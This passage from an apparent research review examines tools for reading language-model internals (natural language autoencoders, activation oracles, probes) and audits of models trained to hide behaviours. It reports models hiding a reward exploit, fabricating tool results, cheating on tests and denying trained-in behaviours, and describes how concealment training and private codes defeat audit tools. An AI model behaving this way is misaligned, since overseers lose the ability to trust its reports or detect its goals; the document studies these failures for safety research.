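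The J-lens provides a second way to examine a model's plans. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that swapping J-lens vectors changed the ending of another line from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, as one would expect if the model had already chosen the ending and was writing towards it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the carrot with an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They took the activation at the line break, before the model had written anything of its own. The description contained guesses at the ending such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit". To test whether this state matters, they edited the description by hand, turning "rabbit" into "mouse", "habit" into "house" and "carrots" into "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into vectors, and the difference between them gave a direction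 for steering:

Δ = *R*(edited) − *R*(original), *h*′ = *h* + α ‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖.

They added it only at the line break. When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers reported a success rate of roughly half. Some of the remaining lines were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"), which suggests that the edit had not produced a complete alternative plan. Replacing the activation entirely with the reconstructor's "mouse" version had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where the 2025 study had located the rhyme.

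The agreement between the three methods is useful evidence because they can fail in different ways. An attribution graph can mislead if the stand-in differs from the model, the J-lens can miss whatever doesn't fit a single token, and an NLA can produce false descriptions. It seems unlikely that all three would produce an early rhyme by accident. The evidence is limited, though, because it is spread across different Claude models and at least two verses. It also all comes from one company, whose researchers knew about "rabbit" before they ran the NLA.

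It also doesn't show that the rest of what the NLA wrote is accurate. The NLA's descriptions of the same prompt mention an introductory line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was never there. Anyone who reads "carrot" and "grab it" can guess "rabbit" without looking inside the model, but the three methods also show when the word becomes available and that the model uses it.

The steering result may have a simpler explanation. The edited text mentioned mice repeatedly, so the vector might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" regardless of what it had been planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the edit didn't name the answer. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty"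 in the NLA descriptions and steered with the resulting difference at a single token, the model gave more odd numbers than when they steered with a random vector.

The researchers take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading. They think the state is connected to the choice but could equally represent the instructions or a leaning towards some output, since steering would have the same effect in each case. The original behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

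### How the descriptions fail

The most obvious failure of NLAs is that they invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA produced a description that had the right theme but wrongly included a citation of a particular chronicle. In general, claims about the subject of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and check what they find by another method. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculating tool rigged to return 492 when the answer was 491. It reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this.

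These rules of thumb come from claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. It is unknown whether they also hold for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the claims people want from an NLA.

Šekrst and Geld explain that the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description that is wrong about what the activation does. Suppose a description states that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half. If someone replaced the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector, regardless of which claim was true.

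The few available measurements fit this argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that, on average, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. However, the difference was too noisy to tell whether a particular claim was true. The share of false claims stayed flat throughout training.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested which of two descriptions the reconstructor of one released NLA turned into a vector closer to the real activation. The activation's own description produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with fluent copies that had one claim altered (35 cases, standard error 6.7 points; chance is 50%). The low rate may be partly due to the test's assumption that the original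 description is true. If the altered claim was already false, the edit replaced one falsehood with another, and there is no reason to expect either description to produce the closer vector.

Rewarding accuracy directly helps up to a point. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training phase in which a language model rewarded claims the text supported and penalised claims it contradicted. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions avoided errors by becoming vague and hedged, which made them unhelpful.

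An NLA's sensitivity to the choice of layer is harder to notice, because it causes the NLA to leave information out. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on layer 24 of the open model Qwen3-8B and tried it on versions of the model with secret words. For six of the words, it revealed the secret more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer, although it had never trained on one. To address this, they gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once. The same problem arose in an audit of a Claude model with a hidden objective, where an NLA at a later layer missed what one near the middle had found. A researcher with an ordinary NLA can only try several layers, and finding nothing at one of them is weak evidence that nothing is there.

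The two models could also develop a private code, because the loss doesn't require readable English. In early runs without the summary-based start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising. To look for subtler codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. None of these changes did much damage, so the information can't lie mainly in the exact wording or order. Denamganaï reached the same conclusion after finding that paraphrasing a description did only 2.1% as much damage as replacing it with the description of another conversation.

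None of these tests would detect a code built from meanings, such as one in which mentioning a king had come to stand for something unrelated to kings. Rewriting the descriptions to make them coherent, which removed contradictory claims, also lowered the reconstruction score considerably. The researchers reasonably attributed this to lost information, but the result deserves more suspicion than it got, because it means the reconstructor was getting information from contradictions that would only confuse a human reader.

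Last, the verbaliser could repeat the input, since an activation is easy to rebuild from the text that produced it. NLAs sometimes quote whole sentences. They can't copy all of a training text, because descriptions are limited to about 500 tokens and the texts were longer, but they have plenty of room for the last few sentences. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee an informative description. Bazzani and Mossing ran a range of tests over 500 steps of training, and scores on all of them improved over the first 100. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing unwritten steps in mathematics problems and when a book was written, while reconstruction kept improving.

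### Does a description say more than the prompt?

Copying the input is a simple case of a more serious problem, which is that a description may convey only information already in the prompt or in the model that writes the description. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model, and they test whether two methods convey any. The first is Pan and colleagues' trained question-answering, the forerunner of activation oracles. The second, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a model that has had no special training.

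Li and colleagues began with the factual questions that earlier work had used to show that these methods succeed, such as which currency a country uses. The describing model receives the target's activations and has to name the currency. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that saw only the prompt, and found that it could pass the benchmark without the activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the text-only model and Pan and colleagues' method both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. For Ministral-8B, the text-only model averaged 68%, Pan and colleagues' method 61%, and Patchscopes 27%.

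The researchers next tested whether a describing model could be reconstructing the prompt unnoticed. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to turn activations back into the text that had produced them, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstructed text. When activations from every token were available, the average across the six kinds of question was again 64%, so the activations held enough of the prompt to explain the method's whole success.

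For the third experiment they invented people. They trained a target model on biographies of these people, so that it knew each one's country, favourite food, favourite sport and so on, and then asked the describing model about them. Only the name appeared in the prompt. The results for Pan and colleagues' method with Llama were:

| Who had learned about the people | Their attributes | Correct answers, across six questions |
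|---|---|---|
| Target model only | In line with what the name suggests | 1% to 72% |
| Target model only | Shuffled between people | 0% to 8% |
| Target model only | Made-up countries, foods and so on | 0% |
| Both models | Made-up | 15% to 33% |
| Describing model only | Made-up | 12% to 45% |

The method did well when a name revealed the answer and badly otherwise. When the attributes were shuffled, the describing model's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, so the describing model was answering from its own associations.

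The last row is the most damaging because the target model had no information about these people, so a faithful description of its activations would have scored zero. Each question in the last two rows had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers were probably luck, but even a lucky guess had to come from a list of made-up foods that only the describing model had. By a simple average, the describing model did no better when the target had the same information (24%) than when it didn't (27%).

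Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, and they used models of around eight billion parameters. The objection still applies to NLAs, because a verbaliser is also a language model with knowledge of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model with the full input would probably score highly on all their quantitative tests, so those tests can't settle the matter. Their success in uncovering a hidden objective doesn't settle it either, because they built the verbaliser from the model they were auditing. It had been through the same training and might have learned the objective from that training, independently of the activation.

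The couplet experiment shows that the state at the line break influences the rhyme, since an edit to the description changed what the target model wrote. It doesn't show whether the verbaliser read "rabbit" from the activation or guessed it from traces of "carrot" and "grab it". In either case, adding a "mouse" direction to a model that is about to write a rhyme might well make it write "mouse".

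Karvonen and colleagues addressed the objection more directly by repeating the test with shuffled attributes. Their oracles were built from the unmodified models and had never learned about the people. The fully trained oracles for open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The oracles therefore recovered some information that existed only in the target's weights, though not much for the open models. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists reconstruction of the surrounding text among the main reasons oracles are hard to evaluate.

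For NLAs, the best answer so far comes from Bazzani and Mossing. They chose three facts that a text implies without stating: the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 wordings, showing it either the document or only NLA descriptions of a few of its activations from reading the document. With almost every wording, Qwen did better with the descriptions. By Li and colleagues' definition, the extra information in the descriptions is privileged, because prompting the model didn't bring it out.

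It is privileged only relative to Qwen, however. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, so a stronger reader had less to gain from the activations. The verbaliser's training may also have made it better than Qwen at inferring such facts from the parts of the text that the activation preserves. If so, Qwen itself may never have made the inference. Giving a copy of Qwen comparable practice on the documents would help show whether Qwen or the verbaliser made it.

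Another of their tests comes closer to unreported actions. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Descriptions of its activations while it invented the result contained phrases such as "mock license records". This suggests that the model represented the result as false while presenting it as real. But a careful reader of the transcript could also see that the tool had failed. The scores also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use them to compare versions of the method.

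Descriptions have been least useful for questions about what a model would have done under other conditions. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last one wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed, and had a judge decide from an NLA description whether the mark had caused the error. Neither their improvements to the method nor training beyond the first 100 steps raised the score. They cite a later study by Karvonen and others, in which several ways of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Activations may hold little information about what the model would do under other conditions, or they may hold it but training the verbaliser for reconstruction doesn't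 reward including it in the description.

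## Testing for actions the model could have taken and did not

When a probe predicts that a model will call a tool, researchers can check the prediction by seeing whether the model calls it. They cannot do this for an unchosen action, which is one the model could have taken at a decision but did not, because the output shows only what the model did.

Finding an alternative in the activations is also not enough to show that it affected the model's choice. The model may encode a route only because the prompt described it, without working out where the route led while it was deciding. Or it may have worked that out without this affecting its choice. Sion argues in *Before the Choice* that three claims need separate evidence: that an alternative can be decoded, that the model worked out where it led during the decision, and that this affected the choice.

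### Rats at a fork

The precedent for such a test is the experiment in which the location decoded from a rat's hippocampus swept down one path and then the other at a fork. Many neurons in the hippocampus are active mainly when the rat is in one place, so researchers can decode a location from their activity. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, found that the decoded location ran ahead of the rat more than behind it, which suggests that it represented possible futures rather than a memory of the path just travelled. The same thing happened at other important decisions, such as when a rat was recovering from an error.

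An advantage of this method is that it doesn't need training examples labelled "path the rat is considering". Researchers learn what a neuron's activity means while the rat is standing in a particular place, then use that to interpret the neuron's activity at the fork. A probe on a language model normally does need labels for the unchosen path, and it can learn to predict them from other information instead of from a representation of that path.

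Later recordings make the sweeps harder to interpret. In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found activity that alternated between two upcoming paths at 8 Hz. The alternation grew stronger as rats approached the decision point, but according to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths*, it didn't appear to directly control which path they took. *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences* reports that the hippocampus also represents alternative paths in an open field with no forks. The review *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* describes activity that may correspond to places behind the animal, on a path it had not just taken. A rat can't change the route it has already taken, so a decoded alternative isn't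 necessarily an option it is considering.

### What else the model might have answered

A language model has one convenience that a rat doesn't. Researchers can return it to the same point in a response and let it continue again. Bigelow and colleagues turned this into a systematic method in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They take one response, go through it token by token, substitute the likeliest alternatives at each position and sample several continuations of each. If *w* is a possible token at position *t*, the probability of ending with answer *a* is then

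*o*ₜ(*a*) = Σ *p*(*w* | text before *t*) · (share of continuations after *w* that end in *a*), summed over *w*.

They call this the outcome distribution. In GPT-3.5, they found that the model's confidence in a final answer sometimes jumped from low to high after a single token.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether the activations of Llama-3.2-3B contain this distribution. In one example, a shop sells a book for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to work out the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit, but the model answered a 3% loss. The correct answer was still a real possibility until the model wrote the word "loss" in its reasoning, when the outcome distribution shifted sharply to the wrong answer.

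They trained a linear probe to predict the outcome distribution from the activation at each token, and measured its error by the KL divergence,

Σ *o*ₜ(*a*) log(*o*ₜ(*a*) / *p*(*a*)), summed over the answers *a*,

where *p* is the probe's prediction and 0 is a perfect match. As a kind of text baseline, they trained the same type of probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2-2B, as it read Llama's text. At layer 8, the error was 0.11 with Llama's own activations and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always betting everything on the most common answer. Most of what the probe could predict was therefore available to another reader of the text, but Llama's activations did somewhat better.

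I would not lean heavily on that difference.

This result comes from only ten questions, and Gemma-2-2B is the smaller model, so it may process the mathematics less well. Zur and colleagues also held out token positions rather than whole questions, so the probe may have been tested on tokens right next to its training tokens, where the distribution is nearly the same.

In a second experiment, Zur and colleagues steered the model towards an answer it had not given. Their vector was the difference between the average activations of 500 responses that ended in that answer and 500 that didn't. In the book example, steering towards "3% profit" worked fairly often until the model wrote "loss", and almost never afterwards. The correlation between steering success and the answer's original probability, both on logarithmic scales, was 0.57 in this example and averaged 0.64 over four examples. Zur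 and colleagues conclude that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the model was representing the other answer. Once "loss" is in the text, the rest of the solution has to fit it, which makes the same vector less effective.

Resampling gives "could have done" a meaning that researchers can check, but it covers only actions that the model would sometimes take by chance. A few hundred samples would usually miss an action with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and an action that the model considered and firmly rejected might never appear. These may be the cases that matter to someone worried about what an agent is ruling out.

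### A correct path that the model doesn't write

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the size of the smallest GPT-3 model, to find a path through a network of numbered nodes. The prompt lists the connections in random order, and the path always runs from node 1 to node 2. Each puzzle has two correct paths, which share only their first and last nodes, and at least one decoy path that starts at node 1 but never reaches node 2. For example, the correct paths could be 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2, and a decoy could be 1–23–7–9. The model writes one correct path, and the researchers test whether its activations also carry information about the other.

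The researchers avoided training a probe to predict the unused path. They used a separate network to compress the activations from the whole prompt, which can amount to more than half a million numbers, into one of 256 codes. They then measured the mutual information between this code *Z* and a similar summary *Y* of a path,

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*z*, *y*) log[*p*(*z*, *y*) / (*p*(*z*) *p*(*y*))], summed over all pairs of values *z* and *y*.

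The researchers measured what they call branch awareness in puzzles that the model solved. They divided the information that the code gives about the unused correct path by the information it gives about the decoy. The information about a path is zero if knowing the code doesn't help to predict the path. For the longer puzzles, they averaged the information over the path's individual nodes.

| Training | Nodes between start and goal | Ratio, unused path to decoy | Puzzles solved |
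|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 2 | 7.60 | 92% |
| Predict several tokens ahead | 2 | 6.29 | 88% |
| Predict the next token | 4 | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens ahead | 4 | 1.82 | 85% |

Every ratio is above 1, so the activations distinguish the unused correct path from a path that goes nowhere. The paths don't overlap, so traces of the path the model wrote can't easily explain the difference.

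A simpler explanation, though, is that the model registers which nodes appear next to a 2, without weighing up two routes. The goal is always node 2, and only the correct paths connect to it. In the example, the prompt contains the connections 8–2 and 13–2, so this alone would give the model information about both correct paths and none about the decoy. It would also fit the study's finding that, in the shorter puzzles, the activations from the prompt carried more information about the second intermediate node, the one beside the goal, than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. A harder comparison would use a decoy that also reached node 2, but by a longer route than the task allows.

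The same study measured how far ahead the activations from the prompt remain informative about the model's state. In models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, they held only about a fifth as much information about the state ten tokens later as about the state at the next token. In the path puzzles, the information didn't fade in this way. How far ahead the activations are informative therefore depends on the task, so a failure to find alternatives in ordinary prose wouldn't tell us much about a model that is choosing a route.

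### Looking for the branch that Gemma rejected

Sion studied the question in a much larger model without task-specific training. Each prompt describes a small graph in which actions A and B lead into separate branches. Each branch passes through several states with arbitrary names, and the final states carry rewards. The model has to answer "A" or "B" without explanation. Sion's target was the second state on the branch the model did not choose.

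An earlier target was the final state on that branch. Before recording any activations, Sion checked 300 trial graphs and found that this state was always paired with the smallest reward in the prompt. A decoder could have identified it by finding the lowest number, without following a path.

Sion also checked that the model could do the task, because failing to decode alternatives from a model that is guessing means little. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B did too badly on graphs with short branches. Gemma-4-31B got 60 out of 60 right on those graphs, and 48 out of 60 on graphs with the longer branches used in the main test.

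The probe combined the activation just before the answer, *z*, with a vector *e*(*c*) for the name of each candidate state *c*. It chose the candidate with the highest score

*s*(*c*) = *z*ᵀ *U V*ᵀ *e*(*c*),

where *U* and *V* are tables of learned weights. There were six candidates. Sion tested the probe on pairs of graphs that differed in the unchosen branch but had the same best action, and counted a success only if the probe was right about both. Independent guessing would succeed in 1 of 36 pairs, or about 0.028.

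Sion fixed the probe and the criteria for success in advance, and opened the test data only once. Across 293 pairs, the probe succeeded at a rate of 0.020. A baseline that used seven simple features of the text and the model's answer, but no activations, reached 0.195. The probe failed the test because it beat only one of the four baselines it had to beat.

The probe failed mostly because of its design. It represented each candidate by the vector for its name alone, outside any context, and with such vectors it couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt named, such as the first state after the chosen action. Linear probes on the same activations identified the model's choice almost perfectly. The failure therefore provides little evidence about whether Gemma represents the other branch.

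### Finding the unchosen path by elimination

Sion then replaced the bare name vectors with Gemma's activations at each name in the prompt. On development data, the new probe found the target in both graphs of a pair about 69% of the time, compared with 2.8% for guessing. That looks like strong evidence that the model represents the path it did not take.

Each graph contains only two states at the second step, one on each branch, so a decoder can find the unchosen state by identifying the chosen one and picking the other. Sion built a decoder that did this, and its success rate was 0.818, higher than that of the probe that looked for the unchosen state directly. The direct probe could also have worked by elimination, so its success can't be taken as evidence about the unchosen branch. Testing more graphs of the same kind would not have resolved this.

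Sion fixed this by building matched worlds, pairs of graphs in which the answer changes but everything a decoder could use to find it by elimination stays the same. The unchosen branch splits in two. In one world, state X leads to a reward and state Y leads to a dead end. In the other, they swap roles. The best action, the chosen branch and the list of candidate names are identical in both worlds. Sion also had to make the dead ends as long as the rewarded paths, because in earlier drafts a decoder could infer the answer from the number of times a name appeared.

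The activations for the names could still have leaked the answer, so in the pairs that matter most, Sion placed the relevant mentions of X and Y before the rules that differ. Gemma's activation at any position depends only on the text up to that position, so those activations had to be the same in both worlds. Sion confirmed that they were bit-for-bit identical.

A decoder that sees only the model's choice, the candidate names and these activations now receives the same input twice. Suppose it answers X with probability *q* and Y otherwise. It must use the same *q* in both worlds, but X is right in one and Y in the other, so its average accuracy is

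½ · *q* + ½ · (1 − *q*) = ½.

More training cannot raise this. To do better, a decoder needs the rules that changed or something computed from them, such as the activation that comes after those rules and just before the answer.

Sion also had to fix how the pairs were scored. The original plan was to count pairs in which both answers were right and compare the result with 0.25, the rate for two independent coin tosses. However, a decoder that always gives different answers in the two worlds, without knowing which is which, gets both right half the time and both wrong half the time, so it scores 0.50. Under the original rule, every simulation of such a decoder counted as a discovery. Sion switched to accuracy per world, on which this decoder scores 0.50, the same as random guessing.

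### What the repaired test found

The first run of the repaired test was inconclusive, because the probe was also poor at reading facts about the chosen branch. Sion added more graphs and selected a layer by how well the probe could read the chosen branch there, without looking at the results for the unchosen one. On new graphs, the results were:

| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|
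| First state on the chosen branch, from 12 candidates | 0.886 |
| How the chosen branch continues | 0.756 |
| How the unchosen branch continues, names before the changed rules | 0.521 |
| How the unchosen branch continues, names after the changed rules | 0.703 |

The matched worlds were designed to produce the 0.521 result, which is not distinguishable from guessing (*p* = 0.18). The 0.703 result shows that the probe could find the unchosen continuation when the names came after the changed rules. With that ordering, decoders that used only the name activations, with or without the model's choice, did no better than chance, so the probe seems to have needed the activation before the answer as well. But Gemma could have recorded how the branch continues while it was reading the names, before it compared the two actions. The 0.703 result is therefore some evidence that the alternative can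 be decoded, but no evidence that the model worked it out in order to decide.

Accuracy was 0.756 for the chosen branch and 0.521 for the rejected one, which suggests that the chosen branch is easier to read. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the name activations could help with the chosen branch. In 26 groups of graphs where they couldn't, accuracy for the chosen branch was still 0.712. Sion picked out those groups after seeing the data and treats the difference as a hypothesis for a new study. The whole repaired test was exploratory, and no confirmatory test followed.

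The 95% interval for the unchosen branch runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so this probe, at this layer and position, probably can't read the rejected continuation nearly as well as it reads the chosen one. Despite this null result, the information might be at another layer or in a form that this probe can't use, or it might have been present earlier and gone by the time of the answer, like the losing routes in Sokoban.

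The model may also have had no need to follow B, since it can answer correctly by starting from the larger reward and tracing it back to A. Sion analysed only graphs in which Gemma chose correctly, which leaves out cases where Gemma might have considered the better action and rejected it.

A different positive control would make such a null result more informative. Both of Sion's controls concern the chosen branch, so they don't show that the probe could read an unchosen branch if the model represented it. One could give Gemma the same graphs and ask it to name the state that the worse action leads through, which requires working out that branch. If the probe can read the branch then, but not when Gemma only chooses between A and B, the natural conclusion is that Gemma doesn't represent the unchosen branch in the same form during an ordinary choice. If the probe fails in both cases, the null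 result is very weak evidence about whether Gemma represents that branch when choosing.

### Testing whether the alternative affected the choice

Even a score well above 0.5 in the matched worlds would not show that Gemma followed the rejected branch while deciding, because a general summary of the graph could carry the same information. Sion proposes varying how much searching a decision requires and checking whether the activations change accordingly. For example, if a model follows a branch state by state, it should need more layers or more reasoning tokens before the end of a longer branch can be decoded.

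Showing that the alternative affected the choice requires an intervention, and Sion did not run one. Such an experiment could copy activations from one run into another, preferably with both runs ending in A. If the first run ended in B, the second might switch to B simply because the copied activations carried that answer.

Suppose that in the first graph, action A leads to a reward of 7 and action B leads to state N, worth 4. The graph also contains a state M, worth 9, which neither action reaches. In the second graph, A is again worth 7, but B leads to M, which is worth only 2. The model should choose A in both graphs. The researcher then takes the part of the activation that encodes where B leads in the second run and copies it into the first run. If the model uses this information to choose, it should now treat B as leading to M, apply the first graph's value of 9, and switch to B.

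| Value of M in the graph receiving the copy | Choice before | Predicted choice after |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A | B |
| 5 | A | A |

The second row is a control that uses the same copied activation but makes M worth less than 7, so the model should still choose A. If both predictions held across many new graphs, a copied answer couldn't explain the results, because the model chose A in the run that supplied the activation. A copied value couldn't explain them either, because B was worth only 2 in that run, and a general push towards B would affect both rows. The remaining explanation would be that the model uses information about where the rejected action leads. Gurnee and colleagues used similar reasoning when they replaced "spider" with "ant" and the model answered 6.

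The researcher has to copy the activation from a position after the rules, such as the one just before the answer, because copying an early layer's activation at the rule itself would amount to rewriting the prompt. If the choice never changes, the alternative may play no part in the choice, or the researcher may have copied the wrong part of the activation.

The closest existing evidence comes from chess, where Cruz found that disrupting one line of play often made Leela favour the other. To test an agent that edits files or sends email, researchers would first have to construct pairs of situations in which the agent rejects the same action, but that action would have different consequences. This is easy in a graph with printed rewards, but much harder when nobody knows what consequences the agent expects.

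## Comparing interviews with internal evidence in audits

Sion could score a probe against the rewards printed with the graphs. An auditor, who investigates a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, usually has no known answers to check findings against. The auditor can question the model, search its training data or read its activations, but rarely has time to do all three thoroughly. When the model denies something, the auditor also has to work out whether it can't report the fact or has learned not to.

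### Unable to report, or trained not to

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model whose advice on matters such as health assumes that the user is a woman. When a user asks the model about their own gender, it replies that it has no information. A model that really had no access to the assumption behind its advice might give the same reply.

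Auditors can test whether a model is withholding a fact or is unable to report it by changing how they prompt it. Training in concealment probably affects mainly how a model answers questions as an assistant, so auditors have it continue a reply that someone else has begun, or write the user's next message. If the model reveals the fact under these prompts, it was able to report it and was withholding it. But a model that has to complete the words "My secret is" will name some secret whether or not it has one, so auditors should also run the same prompts on a copy without the secret to see how often it gives the right answer by chance.

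If nothing gets the model to state a fact that demonstrably guides its behaviour, it becomes more likely that the model cannot report the fact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model may be unable to name its trigger even though other techniques can detect it. The researchers are unsure whether NLAs, which describe activations in English, would help here.

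A model's history can provide the clearest evidence of whether it is withholding information. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave models hidden behaviours, found that the models often confessed when asked, and then trained them not to. A model that could describe its behaviour before this training and denies it afterwards is probably withholding, although the training might also have damaged its ability to report. Developers can make this comparison by questioning earlier versions of their models, but outside auditors usually don't have those versions.

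Researchers can score an audit by running it on a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known trait. If an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, it may have missed something, or there may have been nothing to find. A confession can also be false. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

### Secrets that fit in a sentence

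Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model. The first gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it, like the models on which Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles. The second follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal it. The third has a fixed belief about the user's gender. Before looking for the secrets, the researchers confirmed that the models used them. On questions whose answers depended on gender, for example, the third model did about as well as an ordinary model that had been told the user's gender.

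The auditor was another language model, smaller than the one it audited. It was told what kind of secret to look for and given a single exchange and the output of one technique. It had one guess each for the word and the gender, and five for the encoded instruction.

When the secret-keeping models were answering ordinary requests, words or features read from their activations significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues repeated the test with activations from the original models, which had never learned the secrets. These gave no improvement and sometimes misled the auditor. The useful information must therefore have come from what the models had learned, not from the prompt. (The encoded instruction was a partial exception, because the original model could already decode some of it.)

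The results were different when someone asked for the secret directly. The auditor identified the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time by having the model continue a reply or write the user's message. Guessing the gender would succeed half the time. Reading activations also helped with both secrets, but less. Neither approach did well with the secret word, probably because training had strongly suppressed that word. Questioning worked notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

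Cywiński and colleagues explain that activations gave weaker results because a model can refuse to answer without first retrieving the secret. The activations during a refusal therefore often don't contain the secret, and an auditor who finds nothing in them has learned little. Activations are more informative when the model is using the secret, for example while it gives a hint.

The way researchers build a model organism can also make reading activations look more effective than it is. In an earlier version of the study, the training data for the secret word contained no unrelated conversations, and the word left traces throughout the model's activations, so reading them seemed unrealistically effective. The advantage largely disappeared after the researchers added ten times as many unrelated examples. They also acknowledge that a person might uncover all these secrets just by talking to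 the models for longer.

### Habits that the auditor has to discover

The auditor in that study knew what kind of secret it was looking for. AuditBench removes this advantage. Its 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, using either examples of it or documents describing it, and either a milder or a stronger form of concealment training.

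An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could always hold ordinary conversations with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. It listed ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
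| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply already begun, with the same help | 51.6% |
| These three techniques without the help | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed activations helped only with some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training. On models given the stronger concealment training, the agent did worse with these tools than with conversation alone, by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on examples. No tool of any kind improved the success rate by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which were trained on examples and given the stronger concealment training. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that questioning will work on a model that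 conceals its behaviour well.

Two of the behaviours show how the tools can help. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the version trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, conversation alone exposed this in 1 of 16 audits. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 and an activation oracle to 14, but two of the questioning tools each raised it to 15. Another group gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No tool that used activations helped expose this. But when the agent had the models write the user's messages, they invented users who claimed to work for Anthropic. The agent then tested how the models treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

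This comparison puts the tools that read activations at some disadvantage. The questioning tools added nothing until another model began writing varied prompts for them, but the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle each used the same 50 generic questions, which might never bring up AI law or a researcher from Anthropic. These three tools might do better with varied prompts.

The agent also failed to use some of the evidence it received. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The agent was shown sparse autoencoder features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but it kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A low success rate can therefore result from a weak agent as well as a weak tool, and the tools might rank differently with a more capable agent.

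According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that access to inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. This shows a limit of questioning, but it doesn't show that reading activations would have worked.

### A motive behind the habits

Auditors can see a model's habit without knowing the reason for it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find such a reason. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams discovered the objective.

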